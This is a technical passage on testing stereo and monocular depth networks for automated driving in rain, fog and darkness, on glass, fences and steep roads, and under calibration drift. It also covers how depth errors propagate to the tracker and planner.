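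The label "rain" also covers very different recordings. *RobIA* (2025) reports a D1 of 5.3% for IGEV in rain, while the table above gives 11.0% and Wang and colleagues report a BP-3 of 15.7%. Differences in image size, metric and training may explain some of that spread. Dusk was the worst condition in *RobIA*. RAFT-Stereo had a D1 of 11.5% at dusk, compared with 4.2% in rain and 3.1% in cloud.

Night is worse still. Wang and colleagues tested five older networks, trained only on Scene Flow, on real night images from MS2, a South Korean driving dataset. The networks' BP-3 ranged from 29% to 47%. Semi-global matching, an older, non-learned algorithm, had a BP-3 of 11.7% on MS2 at night and 9.7% by day. If both tests scored the same pixels, the night images still contained enough detail to match, and much of the networks' error came from features learned on bright, rendered scenes.

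### Recent zero-shot networks in rain

Jing and colleagues tested newer networks on the same DrivingStereo weather sets at full resolution. The last column gives the average disparity error in rain.

| Network | D1, cloud | D1, fog | D1, rain | EPE, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo | 3.9% | 7.7% | 27.0% | 3.96 pixels |
| Fast-FoundationStereo, fastest version | 3.9% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 2.80 pixels |
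| Lite Any Stereo V2, size H | 3.0% | 5.8% | 17.8% | 2.43 pixels |
| LightStereo-S | 6.3% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 3.58 pixels |
| MonSter++ | 2.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 2.96 pixels |

FoundationStereo has the lowest error on KITTI of all the networks in that study, but in rain it does worse than LightStereo-S, a small network built for speed. Rain also reverses the ranking of two sizes of Lite Any Stereo V2. Size L has a lower error than size S in sunshine (3.0% against 3.3%) but a higher error in rain (20.6% against 17.4%).

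In rain, MonSter++ gets far fewer pixels wrong than size H, but its average error is larger, so some of its remaining errors must be very large. A tester would want to know whether those errors fall on vehicles. MonSter++ also ran out of memory on the Orin NX, the small embedded computer in the earlier comparison.

Image resolution can change a score as much as the weather does. *ZeroStereo* (2025) trained a version of RAFT-Stereo on stereo pairs generated from single images. In fog, its error on full-size images was 8.66%, against 18.18% for NS-RAFT-Stereo, another version of the same network. On half-size images, the two errors were 1.70% and 3.41%. Both versions did poorly in rain. An error of 3 pixels in a half-size image corresponds to 6 pixels in the original. At half resolution, an obstacle 78 metres from the example rig has a disparity of 3.2 pixels, so an estimate of more than a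 kilometre would count as correct under D1.

The scores in *RobuSTereo* appear to have been measured at half resolution. It reports a D1 of 4.8% for LightStereo in rain, while Jing and colleagues measured 22% to 25% for three sizes of that network, though with different training. The definitions of D1 may also differ, because *RobuSTereo* describes it as counting errors above 3 pixels or 5%, while KITTI counts only errors that exceed both thresholds. The two tables therefore can't be combined into one ranking.

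### What generated weather adds

RobuSTereo's low errors come partly from training on synthetic bad weather, made from ordinary stereo pairs in KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. A language model lists what a scene would contain in rain, such as puddles and dark clouds, and a single-image network estimates the scene's depth. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then repaints the scene to match the list, while an add-on, ControlNet, keeps the result consistent with the estimated depth. Because the shapes stay in place, the original disparities can still serve as labels.

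The generator must add the same weather to both images. If it put a puddle in the left image and dry tarmac in the right, the network would learn to match things that don't correspond. A consistency module therefore pairs similar patches from the two images, merges the most similar pairs while the generator works on them, and separates them afterwards. The generated data gave StereoBase, the network on which RobuSTereo builds, an overall D1 of 2.05% with this module and 6.00% without it, which is no better than the 5.97% from Scene Flow alone.

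The comparison with rival networks is less impressive than it looks. Most of them trained only on Scene Flow, whereas RobuSTereo's weather images began as KITTI photographs of real roads. *RobuSTereo* includes the experiments needed to separate the effects:

| StereoBase trained on | D1, all weather | D1, rain |
|---|---|---|
| Scene Flow | 5.97% | 8.61% |
| KITTI, original images | 2.28% | 2.86% |
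| Generated weather | 2.05% | 2.22% |
| Generated weather, with RobuSTereo's encoder | 1.60% | 1.94% |

About 84% of the improvement came from real road images in ordinary weather. The generated weather helped mainly in rain, where it cut IGEV's error from 4.9% to 3.5%. In fog, IGEV did slightly better with the original KITTI images. The last part of the improvement came from the new encoder, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer designed to remove noise from features.

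DrivingStereo is also an easy test of fog. Ding and colleagues note that visibility remains fairly good in all four of its foggy sequences, so a carmaker that quoted only the 1.6% from DrivingStereo would be reporting performance in mild fog. On SeeingThroughFog, a dataset with harsher weather, RobuSTereo's D1 was 10.1% in light fog, 15.7% in rain, 20.1% in dense fog and 23.4% in snow.

### Training without laser labels

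Wang and colleagues trained their network, RoSe, without distance labels from the road. Self-supervised stereo networks normally learn by reconstructing the left image from the right. Rain and darkness make this method less reliable, because reflections or noise can differ between the cameras, and then even a correct disparity gives a poor reconstruction.

RoSe therefore trains on clear stereo pairs matched with rainy, foggy and night versions of the same scenes, which an image translation network generates. The first training step processes the clear and altered versions side by side and penalises differences between their features and between their disparities. The second step freezes the trained network and uses its disparities for the clear images as labels to train a new copy on both clear and altered images. A filter removes labels where the left and right disparity maps differ by more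 than a pixel.

The table shows BP-3 on real images. DrivingStereo supplied the first three conditions and MS2 the night images.

| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 1.3% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| Clear and translated | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 5.5% |

Training on the translated images raised the error by 0.3 points in clear weather and cut it by three-quarters in rain. The method matters as much as the extra images. When ChiTransformer, an older self-supervised network, trained on the same mixture, its error in rain rose from 13.1% to 15.6%. These results are not zero-shot, because RoSe trained on clear-weather drives from the same datasets used for testing. A version trained only on the Scene Flow dataset had a BP-3 of 4.8% in rain and 20.8% at night.

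*RobIA* keeps training the network while the car drives. Its D1 at dusk was 8.3%, compared with 11.5% for RAFT-Stereo without adaptation. Training during driving would complicate a safety case, since the network on the road would no longer be the one the engineer tested.

### One camera at night and in rain

Yan and colleagues adapted a single-camera depth network to night and rain. They first trained Manydepth, which compares consecutive frames, on daytime drives. They then trained a second network on generated night and rain images to reproduce the daytime network's depth, camera motion and cost volume. The cost volume compares features between frames for each candidate depth, so it carries information about motion as well as shape.

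The next stage used real night and rain images without labels. Training gave more weight to areas where the daytime network and the second network agreed. It also pushed the distribution of predicted depths towards the daytime distribution, which is the "structure prior" in the paper's title. That prior could mislead the network in a night-time traffic jam, where nearly everything is close.

On nuScenes, the average depth error fell from 24.4% of the true distance to 17.1% at night, and from 13.5% to 12.7% in rain. In a zero-shot test on DrivingStereo, the single-frame version had an error of 17.1% in rain and 12.8% in fog, compared with 12.6% in fog for an older method, md4all. For comparison, the 5-metre margin at 100 km/h allows an error of about 6% in the obstacle's depth.

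### Optical flow and scene flow

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) adds 20 kinds of corruption to the animated Spring images, including blur, noise, compression and weather. The raindrops and snowflakes move in three dimensions, so their positions are consistent between the two cameras and from frame to frame. Frost forms a different pattern on each lens.

The benchmark measures how far a network's estimates shift when the images are damaged. Rain shifted RAFT's optical flow by 42 pixels on average, fog by 2.0 and a change in brightness by 0.9. FlowNet2 withstood noise best of the nine optical flow networks but had the largest shift in rain, at 64 pixels. Rain shifted RAFT-Stereo's disparities by 79 pixels on average, and fog by 1.6.

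In tests of two scene flow networks, rain shifted the optical flow from RAFT-3D by 28 pixels and from M-FUSE by 10, while fog shifted both by about 2. Both networks use stereo images, so the results are weak evidence about networks that use a single camera.

These figures measure stability, not accuracy, so a network that gave the same answer for every image would get a perfect score. Oei and colleagues used only one severity for each kind of damage and left glare for later work. They set the severity by how much the image changed, so a tester can't convert the results into millimetres of rain per hour.

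No monocular scene flow model described earlier has a published error score for real rain, fog, darkness or low sun. Sun and colleagues published only example pictures for nuScenes, which includes night driving. Liang and colleagues give a single average for Virtual KITTI 2, without separating its rain and fog versions. Scoring those versions separately would be an easy first test. Until someone also tests on real roads, developers have no basis for relying on monocular scene flow in these conditions when they make a safety case.

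### When the reference values are wrong

Most real driving datasets take their true distances from lidar, which is also less reliable in bad weather. Fog droplets can reflect a laser pulse back early, making the labelled distance too short. A wet road can reflect the pulse away from the sensor, leaving no label or a false one. Yan and colleagues show a rainy DrivingStereo scene in which reflections caused the lidar to fail.

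Pixels without labels are left out of the score. They are probably among the hardest, so leaving them out makes the network look more accurate than it is. DrivingStereo's label cleaning probably adds to this effect. Wrong labels that remain after the cleaning, by contrast, make a good network look less accurate.

Comparing networks on the same images can help show whether errors come from the networks or the labels. In rain, MonSter++'s output differs from DrivingStereo's labels on 7.5% of pixels, and FoundationStereo's on 27.0%. Bad labels can't easily explain that 19.5-point gap unless MonSter++ learned the labels' mistakes from DrivingStereo's training images, which an assessor should check.

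A tester can measure the distances to stationary objects on a clear day, then test at the same place in bad weather. Ding and colleagues recorded over 40 minutes of stereo driving in real fog, about 34,000 frames, and drove the same routes again in clear, overcast weather. A map built from the clear drive could supply the distances to walls and lamp posts in the foggy drive. Distances to moving vehicles need another source, such as a target car with accurate satellite positioning.

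### Real, staged and artificial weather

Each source of test images has its own gaps.

| Evidence | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real drives | Water, light and camera faults in their true combination | Control over severity, reliable labels, and enough examples of rare weather |
| Fog chamber | Chosen visibility and measured distances | Variety, since the few scenes are fixed and stationary |
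| Image corruptions | The same frame with and without the damage | Physical units, and effects such as glare that need new lighting |
| Generated weather | Many varied images that keep their original labels | Assurance that the added detail resembles real weather |

Artificial weather can make a network look better than it is. When Yan and colleagues tested the network from their first training stage, its relative depth error was 70% larger on real images than on generated images of the same condition. The scenes differed, but a carmaker that tests only on generated images should still expect substantially larger errors on real ones. When fog is added to real photographs, mistakes in the estimated depth map can also put the wrong amount of fog on an object. Ding and colleagues also point out that most researchers apply the fog equation directly to pixel values, ignoring the camera's nonlinear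 brightness adjustment.

Oei and colleagues are more optimistic and say that results on their corrupted images indicate robustness in the real world. That may be true of how models rank, but the results don't give the error in pixels on a particular road, which is needed to apply the braking limits. Corruptions and generated weather are therefore best for finding weaknesses with little effort. Claims about how a system performs on the road need to be supported by staged tests at known distances and real drives.

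### A test by condition, severity, distance and object

The tester first chooses severity levels that the car's makers can relate to the operational design domain. The levels below are illustrative and don't come from a standard.

| Condition | Measure of severity | Example levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility | 300, 150 and 75 m |
| Rain | Rainfall, on a fully wet road | 2, 10 and 30 mm per hour |
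| Dirty lens | Share of one camera's image covered | 2%, 10% and 25% |
| Darkness | Lighting of the road | Street lamps, headlamps only, oncoming headlamps |
| Low sun | Angle between the sun and the camera's direction | 30, 15 and 5 degrees |

At each level of rain, fog, darkness or glare, the test car approaches a stationary car and a pedestrian in dark clothing, and also drives along an empty lane to reveal phantom obstacles. The tester runs the network at its working resolution and groups the results by distance, for instance in 20-metre steps out to 120 metres. For the two real obstacles, the tester should record the signed disparity error of the object as a whole and the longest run of frames with an unsafe error. For a scene flow network, the tester also needs a moving target to measure the error in closing speed.

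Combinations such as rain at night need separate tests, because a wet road reflects lamps. Tests should also cover raindrops on each lens alone and on both together.

Testers should count independent approaches to a target rather than frames. DrivingStereo's foggy test set has 500 frames, but if they all come from its four foggy sequences, they provide only a few independent samples. If a network completes 300 independent approaches without a failure for one combination of condition, level and target, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate for that combination is below 1%. Five conditions, three levels and three targets make 45 combinations, which would require 13,500 approaches. Few carmakers could stage that many, so the tester can use corrupted and generated images to find the combinations where the network is likely to perform worst, and concentrate track time on those.

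The report should give the error for the worst groups alongside the average. If the network fails in 20% of foggy approaches and fog makes up 2% of the test, fog adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The report should list groups with too few approaches as untested, not as passed.

If the estimates fail in one group of test conditions, the maker can limit where and how fast the car drives. Suppose the estimates in heavy rain are reliable only up to 50 metres. With the same half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from about 65 km/h, with no margin. The maker can then lower the car's maximum speed in heavy rain or exclude such rain from the operational design domain.

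## Testing unusual surfaces, shapes and camera set-ups

Stereo matching can also fail on a dry, bright day. Both cameras need to see the same point on a surface, and that point has to look different from its neighbours. The cameras must also still be in their calibrated positions. Glass, railings and a slightly bent camera bracket each break one of these conditions, but the resulting errors would barely change the average error over ordinary road images.

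### Mirrors, metal and glass

A flat mirror shows both cameras the same virtual image, which lies as far behind the mirror as the real object stands in front of it. Suppose a mirrored building 20 metres ahead reflects a tree 10 metres behind the car. With the example rig, where fB is 500, the building's surface has a disparity of 25 pixels, but the reflected tree has a disparity of 10 pixels, the same as an object 50 metres away. Both images show the tree sharply, so the network finds an excellent match and places the wall 30 metres too far away. Polished metal causes the same kind of error, but an outward curve makes the error smaller. If a bumper bulges outwards with a radius of 1 metre, its reflections appear no more than about half a metre behind the metal.

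Stereo networks can match the background seen through clear glass instead of the glass itself. In an example from *FAST* (2026), which presents a general-purpose matching network, FoundationStereo and another recent stereo network gave parts of a transparent object the disparity of the background. A car's rear window probably does little harm, because the bodywork around it keeps the median depth over the vehicle correct. A glass bus shelter or transparent noise barrier has only a thin frame, which may not be enough to keep the median correct.

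The best published comparison uses Booster, the indoor dataset of glass and shiny objects. Fast-FoundationStereo (Wen et al.) reports these zero-shot results at a quarter of the original resolution, so a 2-pixel error equals 8 pixels in the full image.

| Network | Error above 2 pixels | Error above 8 pixels | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.13 pixels |
| Fast-FoundationStereo | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.54 pixels |
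| Stereo Anywhere | 9.0% | 3.3% | 1.21 pixels |
| RAFT-Stereo | 17.8% | 9.2% | 3.59 pixels |
| RT-IGEV, same training data as Fast-FoundationStereo | 18.2% | 10.2% | 4.20 pixels |
| RT-IGEV, Scene Flow only | 23.1% | 12.5% | 5.03 pixels |

RT-IGEV, a fast network without a monocular prior, improved with more training data but remained far behind Fast-FoundationStereo. The features that Fast-FoundationStereo learned from its teacher probably explain much of the gap.

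These totals are a poor measure of error on glass. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored Booster's transparent regions separately. RAFT-Stereo, after extra training on the paper's own images, had an error above 2 pixels on 67.8% of transparent pixels, 13.1% of the others and 17.6% overall. These figures imply that transparent regions make up only about 8% of the scored pixels. In the worst case, all of FoundationStereo's 5.2% error would be in those regions, and the network would be wrong on more than 60% of the glass.

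Several newer networks have lower reported errors on Booster. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Reinforced Efficient Attention Tuning Equipped with Normals for Robust Stereo Matching*, added estimates of surface direction and altered training images to imitate shiny and transparent surfaces. They report an error 8.5% lower than MonSter's. *PromptStereo* (2026) reports an error less than half that of the next best network, but only after training on much more data than Scene Flow. WAVE-Stereo has no monocular prior, and Liu and colleagues attribute its better matches on glass and shiny surfaces to the way it shifts and compares features. These results are all from indoor scenes, so a carmaker still has to test glass at road distances.

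### Fences, blank walls and chains

A gate made of identical upright bars offers the network several good matches. Suppose the bars are 15 centimetres apart, the cameras 50 centimetres apart and the gate 20 metres away. The bars then repeat every 7.5 pixels in the image. The correct disparity is 25 pixels, but 32.5, 17.5 and 10 pixels also line up bars with bars, and they correspond to 15.4, 28.6 and 50 metres. In general, if the network matches each bar to one k bars away, the estimated distance Z′ is

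Z′ = Z·B/(B − kp)

where Z is the true distance, B the camera spacing and p the bar spacing. A mismatch of one bar (k = 1) makes this gate appear 43% too far away at any distance and with any lens. A car approaching at 50 km/h, with the earlier delay and braking, must start to brake 23 metres away. If the mismatch persists, the gate is only 16 metres away by then, and the car hits it at about 33 km/h.

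The network can also assign high confidence to this wrong answer. A reflection on one bar, visible to only one camera, may make the false match score slightly better than the true one. If the scores are 12 and 9, the usual conversion into weights gives the false match 95% and the true match 5%. A confidence measure based on having one clear peak would then accept the estimate. Checking the left disparity map against the right one may not reveal the error, because the one-bar shift is consistent in both directions. Only something that breaks the pattern, such as a gatepost or a sign, shows which match is right.

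On a blank wall, all candidates match about equally well. The network has to rely on the wall's edges or its monocular prior, as with the plain trailer earlier, but the edges may lie outside the image.

Thin objects cover too few pixels to match. A chain 1 centimetre thick, hung across a driveway 20 metres away, is half a pixel high. In FoundationStereo's quarter-resolution cost volume, the chain fills an eighth of a cell's height and the background fills the rest. The chain also runs along the row the network searches, and its links repeat every few pixels. Wen and colleagues show an example in which their filtering handles thin, repeated structures better than an ordinary filter, but they do not score such objects separately.

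Outlines can be wrong on larger objects too. In *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?*, Tang, Damaraju and Zickler (2026) rendered objects from a deliberately simple family of shapes, with little image detail at some edges. Several leading stereo networks made systematic errors at those edges, even after training on the same shapes. At 50 metres, a 5-pixel error in an edge misplaces the side of a load by 25 centimetres, which matters when the car has to pass it.

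### When the monocular prior helps

*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the mirrors that defeat stereo matching and the pictures that mislead single-image networks. It keeps the ordinary cost volume and adds a second, built from depth maps that Depth Anything V2 produces for each image. The second volume compares surface directions, so a reflection matters less if the single-image depth is right. Stereo matching tends to measure the depth of the reflected scene instead of the mirror, so the network also removes candidate matches that lie behind the monocular depth estimate where that estimate is reliable and nearer than the stereo one.

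With training only on Scene Flow, these changes cut RAFT-Stereo's error on Booster from 17.8% to 9.0%. Adding monocular information without retraining cut it only to 15.9%, and raised the error on Middlebury's ordinary indoor scenes from 11.2% to 15.0%. Stereo Anywhere still had difficulty with glass. On LayeredFlow, which contains transparent objects, it was wrong by more than 5 pixels at 45% of the labelled points, compared with 72% for RAFT-Stereo.

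To test the opposite failure, the researchers recorded MonoTrap, a set of 26 scenes with illusions such as holes painted on walls and floors. The table gives the average depth error as a share of the true distance.

| Network | Average depth error on MonoTrap | Within 5% of the true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 53.5% | 15% of pixels |
| Depth Anything V2, more robust scaling | 27.9% | 19% of pixels |
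| RAFT-Stereo | 5.0% | 77% of pixels |
| Stereo Anywhere | 3.5% | 80% of pixels |

Bartolomei and colleagues conclude that their network can ignore the prior when it is unreliable. The result supports this conclusion for painted holes, which look farther away than the wall. But the rule for mirrors favours the monocular estimate when it is nearer, so a tester should also try paintings on the road that seem to stand up from it.

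Such paintings do fool single-image networks. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, and cropped each one to remove some of the surroundings. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the full image but predicted obstacles from a crop of the painted section. The view from a car changes in a similar way as the car approaches and the painting fills more of the image. The benchmark measures false bumps and instability without true distances, so it can't give an error in metres.

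Stereo images contain enough information to reject a painted obstacle, if the system uses it. Suppose a painting on the road looks, from a camera 1.5 metres above the road, like a box half a metre high standing 50 metres ahead. The paint covers the road from 50 to 75 metres ahead, so its disparity falls from 10 pixels at the bottom of the picture to 6.7 at the top. A real box would have a disparity of 10 pixels throughout. Similarly, a picture of a road on a wall has the wall's disparity everywhere, however deep the picture looks.

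The results from Yao and colleagues agree with this geometry. On their 617 real test images of pictures, screens and painted surfaces, RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than 2 pixels on 24% of pixels and Depth Anything V2 on 61%. DUSt3R was wrong on 53% even though it receives more than one view, which Yao and colleagues attribute to a strong monocular bias. A second view therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on matching. The scene flow model from Liang and colleagues may have the same weakness, because its structure comes from DUSt3R.

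The prior that fills in a framed glass door or the plain side of a lorry therefore causes errors when a familiar appearance hides an unfamiliar shape and the network gives the prior too much weight. Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model, which combines images with text, to judge which estimate to trust in each region. With this method, their network was still wrong on 57% of the transparent area, compared with 80% without monocular information.

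### Calibration drift

The two cameras in a stereo rig must also keep their relative direction. If one camera turns slightly left or right, its image shifts sideways by about f times the angle in radians, and every disparity changes by that amount. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 0.02 degrees shifts the disparity by 0.35 pixels, which is nearly all of the 0.38 pixels that a 5-metre margin allows at 100 km/h. A camera module 3 centimetres wide turns that far if one edge moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

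The table gives the estimated distance when the turn makes disparities too small.

| Turn of one camera | Change in disparity | Object at 20 m | Object at 50 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01° | 0.17 pixels | 20.1 m | 50.9 m | 103.6 m |
| 0.05° | 0.87 pixels | 20.7 m | 54.8 m | 121.1 m |
| 0.1° | 1.75 pixels | 21.5 m | 60.6 m | 153.6 m |

A turn the other way makes everything look too close. At 0.1 degrees, an object 100 metres away appears 74 metres away, so the car brakes early.

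Tilting one camera up or down causes a different error. A tilt of 0.05 degrees shifts the image vertically by 0.87 pixels, so the network searches the wrong row. It can still match upright edges, but a guardrail that slopes at 10 degrees in the image crosses the searched row about 5 pixels to one side of its true match. The disparity on the guardrail may be wrong by about 5 pixels while the disparity on a nearby lamp post looks correct.

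Testers can simulate these faults using existing recordings, because turning a camera on the spot changes the image in a way that doesn't depend on how far away objects are. Software can warp one image of each recorded pair as if the camera had turned by 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 degrees, then run the network again. The engineer also has to measure how far the real bracket moves with heat, vibration and a knock from a car wash, to know which simulated angles are realistic.

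### Different cameras and steep roads

Z = fB/d should still hold after a change of camera spacing if the software has the new value of B, but the network has to find different disparities. Moving the example cameras from 50 to 30 centimetres apart reduces the disparity at 78 metres from 6.4 to 3.8 pixels, and the permitted error at 100 km/h from 0.38 to 0.23 pixels. The false match on the earlier gate also moves from 43% to 100% too far away. The eight synthetic datasets that Wen and colleagues compared with their own all keep the spacing fixed, so a network trained on them needs more testing on a new rig.

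With one camera, a change of lens or mounting height can cause distance errors even when the calibration is perfect. A lens with twice the focal length makes a car look twice as large, so a network that doesn't receive the focal length may estimate half the true distance. Height matters because the network can learn to judge distance from where an object touches the road. If it was trained with cameras 1.5 metres above the road and is then used in a van with the camera at 2.2 metres, a tyre 30 metres away appears as low in the image as one about 20 metres away did in training. The network may therefore underestimate the distance.

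Steep roads undermine the same cue. If a ramp with a 10% gradient begins 20 metres ahead, its surface at 40 metres is 2 metres above the level road and half a metre above a camera at the usual height of 1.5 metres. That part of the ramp appears above the camera's horizon, where a rule that assumes flat ground can't give a distance. Its disparity is still 12.5 pixels, so a stereo network can measure its distance unless it has learned to predict sky or a distant wall there. Tests should include the approach to a ramp, the crest of a hill and the dip before a bridge, with the car both empty and fully loaded, because luggage changes the camera's pitch.

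### Restoring the scale of monocular depth

A proposal from 2024 corrected the scale while the system was running instead of retraining for every camera. Marsal, Chapoutot and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Test-Time Adaptation for Zero-Shot Monocular Metric Depth Estimation*, started from the output d of Depth Anything, which gives inverse depth with an unknown scale and offset. The true depth D then satisfies

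1/D = αd + β

For each image, software takes a few points at known distances, finds the values of α and β that fit most of them while ignoring outliers, and applies those values to every pixel. The points can come from a simple lidar, or from matching two frames when an inertial sensor supplies the camera's movement.

On KITTI, the average depth error was 6.0% with a 16-beam lidar, 13.1% with a single beam and 9.3% with the better of two frame-matching methods. Fine-tuning Depth Anything on KITTI gave 4.6%. The lidar errors are probably too low, because Marsal and colleagues simulated the sensor by selecting lines from the same reference data that they used for scoring. The frame-matching test included only pairs in which the camera had moved more than 1.5 metres or turned more than 5 degrees. At ten frames a second, a car driving straight moves that far between consecutive frames only above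 54 km/h, so at lower speeds the method would need to compare frames further apart.

Later work still fits a scale and an offset. Yao and colleagues (2025) and Stereo Anywhere both fit them to the disparities from a stereo network, so the second camera replaces the lidar. This works only if enough matches are right. Other networks build camera information into the estimate, as DePT3R does with the focal length.

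Small networks still have this problem. In *ZipDepth*, Tosi, Bartolomei and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 6.1 million parameters to imitate Depth Anything V2 on 14.1 million images. It processes 34 images a second on an Orin NX limited to 15 watts, compared with 0.3 for the large version of Depth Anything V2. They note that earlier small networks, tied to one camera and one kind of scene, failed without warning elsewhere. ZipDepth covers far more kinds of scene, but its output still has no scale in metres, so a car would need a correction like the one from 2024.

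### Collisions with towed, jointed and thin objects

Recall reports describe real examples of unusual geometry and motion in traffic. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. In its February 2024 recall, Waymo told the US regulator, NHTSA, that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup's orientation did not match the tow truck's.

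In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge. Cruise said the car had detected both sections at first, and kept relying on the predicted movement of the front section after the rear one hid it. The rear section was visibly slowing down, but the car braked too late. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles to change the software.

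Waymo issued another recall in May 2025, covering about 1,200 cars, after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. The remedy was again a software update. The public description does not show whether the software missed the barriers or detected them and misjudged what they were.

Waymo's and Cruise's cars combined lidar, radar and cameras, and both companies blamed prediction rather than a sensor for the collisions with the pickup and the bus. The three recalls are therefore not evidence about the accuracy of camera depth, but they are a good source of test scenes. An articulated bus is a hard case for a scene flow network trained like RAFT-MSF++, with one rigid movement per object, because the bus's two sections can turn and slow differently. The chains and gates combine thin shapes with repeated patterns, so a car that relied on stereo alone might do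 worse on them than one with lidar.

### Finding rare geometry

A tester can start by listing hazards, grouped by how each could mislead the network. The first entries come from accident reports, recall reports and the network's known weaknesses.

| Hazard | What to vary | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored or glass wall | Viewing angle and what lies behind or in front | Too far away |
| Gate or railings | Bar spacing relative to camera spacing | Jumps between several distances |
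| Plain lorry or tunnel wall | Share of the view that it fills | A guess from the edges or the prior |
| Chain, cable or barrier arm | Thickness and direction | The distance of the background |
| Picture on a wall, lorry or road | Size and visible surroundings | The depth that the picture suggests |
| Towed or jointed vehicle | Angle and relative movement of the parts | Wrong closing speed |
| Ramp, crest or loaded car | Gradient and camera pitch | Road mistaken for an obstacle, or the reverse |

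Attackers can also design patterns to mislead a network, so the list should include deliberate deception.

Fleet recordings reveal hazards that nobody thought to list. Engineers can search them for sudden braking, interventions by safety drivers, and places where the stereo distance jumps while the wheel sensors show steady movement. This search would also find the one-bar mismatch. When the car is driving at 50 km/h, the false distance to the gate shrinks at 71 km/h, which is impossible because the gate is stationary.

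Simulation can then turn one recorded gate into hundreds, with different bar spacings, distances and lighting. Before using the results, the tester should check that the renderer gives the depth of a glass surface rather than of the scene behind it. Lidar often can't measure the distance to real glass. One solution is to cover the glass with paper, measure the distance, and remove the paper before recording the test images.

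Testers can search unlabelled recordings efficiently by looking for scenes where models disagree, and such disagreement can also serve as a live alarm. They can reverse the filter that Wen and colleagues applied to their internet videos, and keep the image pairs on which stereo and single-image estimates disagree. The models should have different origins. ZipDepth is a poor choice for checking FoundationStereo, because FoundationStereo uses features from Depth Anything V2 and ZipDepth imitates that model, so a painting could cause errors in both. Lidar on a few development cars is a better check for pictures and fences, though not for glass.

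Reviewers should sort the disagreements by cause and add each new kind to the hazard list. They can then use the number of kinds that have appeared only once to estimate roughly how much remains to be found. If 12 of 200 independent disagreements are the only one of their kind, about 6% of future disagreements from the same roads will be of a kind not yet on the list. The estimate covers only failures on which the models disagree, and reviewers must start it again when the car moves to a new region or gets a new camera.

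## Measuring what perception errors do to the planner

Tests in bad weather and on unusual geometry record many distance errors, only some of which would cause a collision. Others would never change the car's path. To tell them apart, the engineer has to trace the errors through the rest of the software and simulate how the car drives as a result.

### From a wrong pixel to the brakes

Suppose the example rig sees a van 50 metres ahead. The perception software groups the van's pixels into one obstacle and takes their median depth as its distance. Because the van covers hundreds of pixels, the median removes scattered errors almost completely, but it doesn't correct an error that all the pixels share, such as the shift from a turned camera. The median can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. If the network gives 45% of the van's pixels the depth of the wall behind it, the median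 is still the van's depth, but at 55% it is the wall's.

The tracker calculates the van's speed from successive positions, which amplifies noise between frames, and then smooths the result over time. It predicts where the van should appear next, so it can keep tracking it through a few missing frames. But if the estimated distance jumps too far, the tracker may start a second track at the new position. The planner then receives a phantom vehicle, and the track of the real van expires after a few more frames.

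An error in estimated speed causes a larger position error the further ahead the planner predicts. If a van's estimated speed is wrong by 1 m/s, its predicted position is off by 3 metres after three seconds and 8 metres after eight. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one prediction network, the best of five forecasts was off by an average of 0.8 metres after three seconds and 10.2 metres after eight.

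The planner filters out many errors, because most objects in view don't limit the car's path, but it amplifies errors that push a decision over a threshold. For example, a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic might require a five-second gap. An oncoming vehicle 62.5 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h will arrive in 4.5 seconds. If the estimated disparity is one pixel too small, the vehicle appears to be 71.4 metres and 5.1 seconds away, and the car pulls out.

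The car's mass then limits the effect of brief mistakes. A tenth of a second of false braking at 6 m/s² slows the car by only about 2 km/h. But the car's response also changes the next image. Some distance errors shrink as the car gets closer, as in the braking example, while other mistakes grow. Only a test that lets the car move can show which mistakes shrink and which grow.

### Errors that last

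Most of these filters average over time, which helps only if the errors differ from frame to frame. Suppose each distance estimate has a typical error of 5 metres, about what a one-pixel error causes at 50 metres, and the tracker averages ten frames. The table shows the typical error after averaging. A correlation of 0 means that each frame's error is independent of the last, and 1 means that all ten errors are the same. For values in between, the correlation between two frames' errors shrinks by the same factor with each additional frame separating them.

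| Correlation between consecutive frames | Typical error after averaging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 m |
| 0.5 | 2.5 m |
| 0.9 | 4.3 m |
| 1 | 5.0 m |

The tracker also becomes overconfident. Most trackers treat the errors as independent, so after ten frames the tracker would report an uncertainty of 1.6 metres in every row of the table. A planner that uses this figure leaves too little room. Most of the earlier failures persist across frames: a turned camera, a wrong scale, a one-bar mismatch on a gate, or a reflection that stays in view for a second or more.

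### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the planner on a recorded drive and compares each planned path with the one the human driver took. The planned path doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planned path, so each decision changes the next camera images.

Open-loop tests need few resources and can use real images, but they don't show how errors build up. Suppose every plan takes the car 5 centimetres too far to the left over half a second. An open-loop test records a 5-centimetre error each time because it puts the car back on the recorded path at every step. In a closed loop, the car is a metre out of position after ten seconds if nothing corrects the drift.

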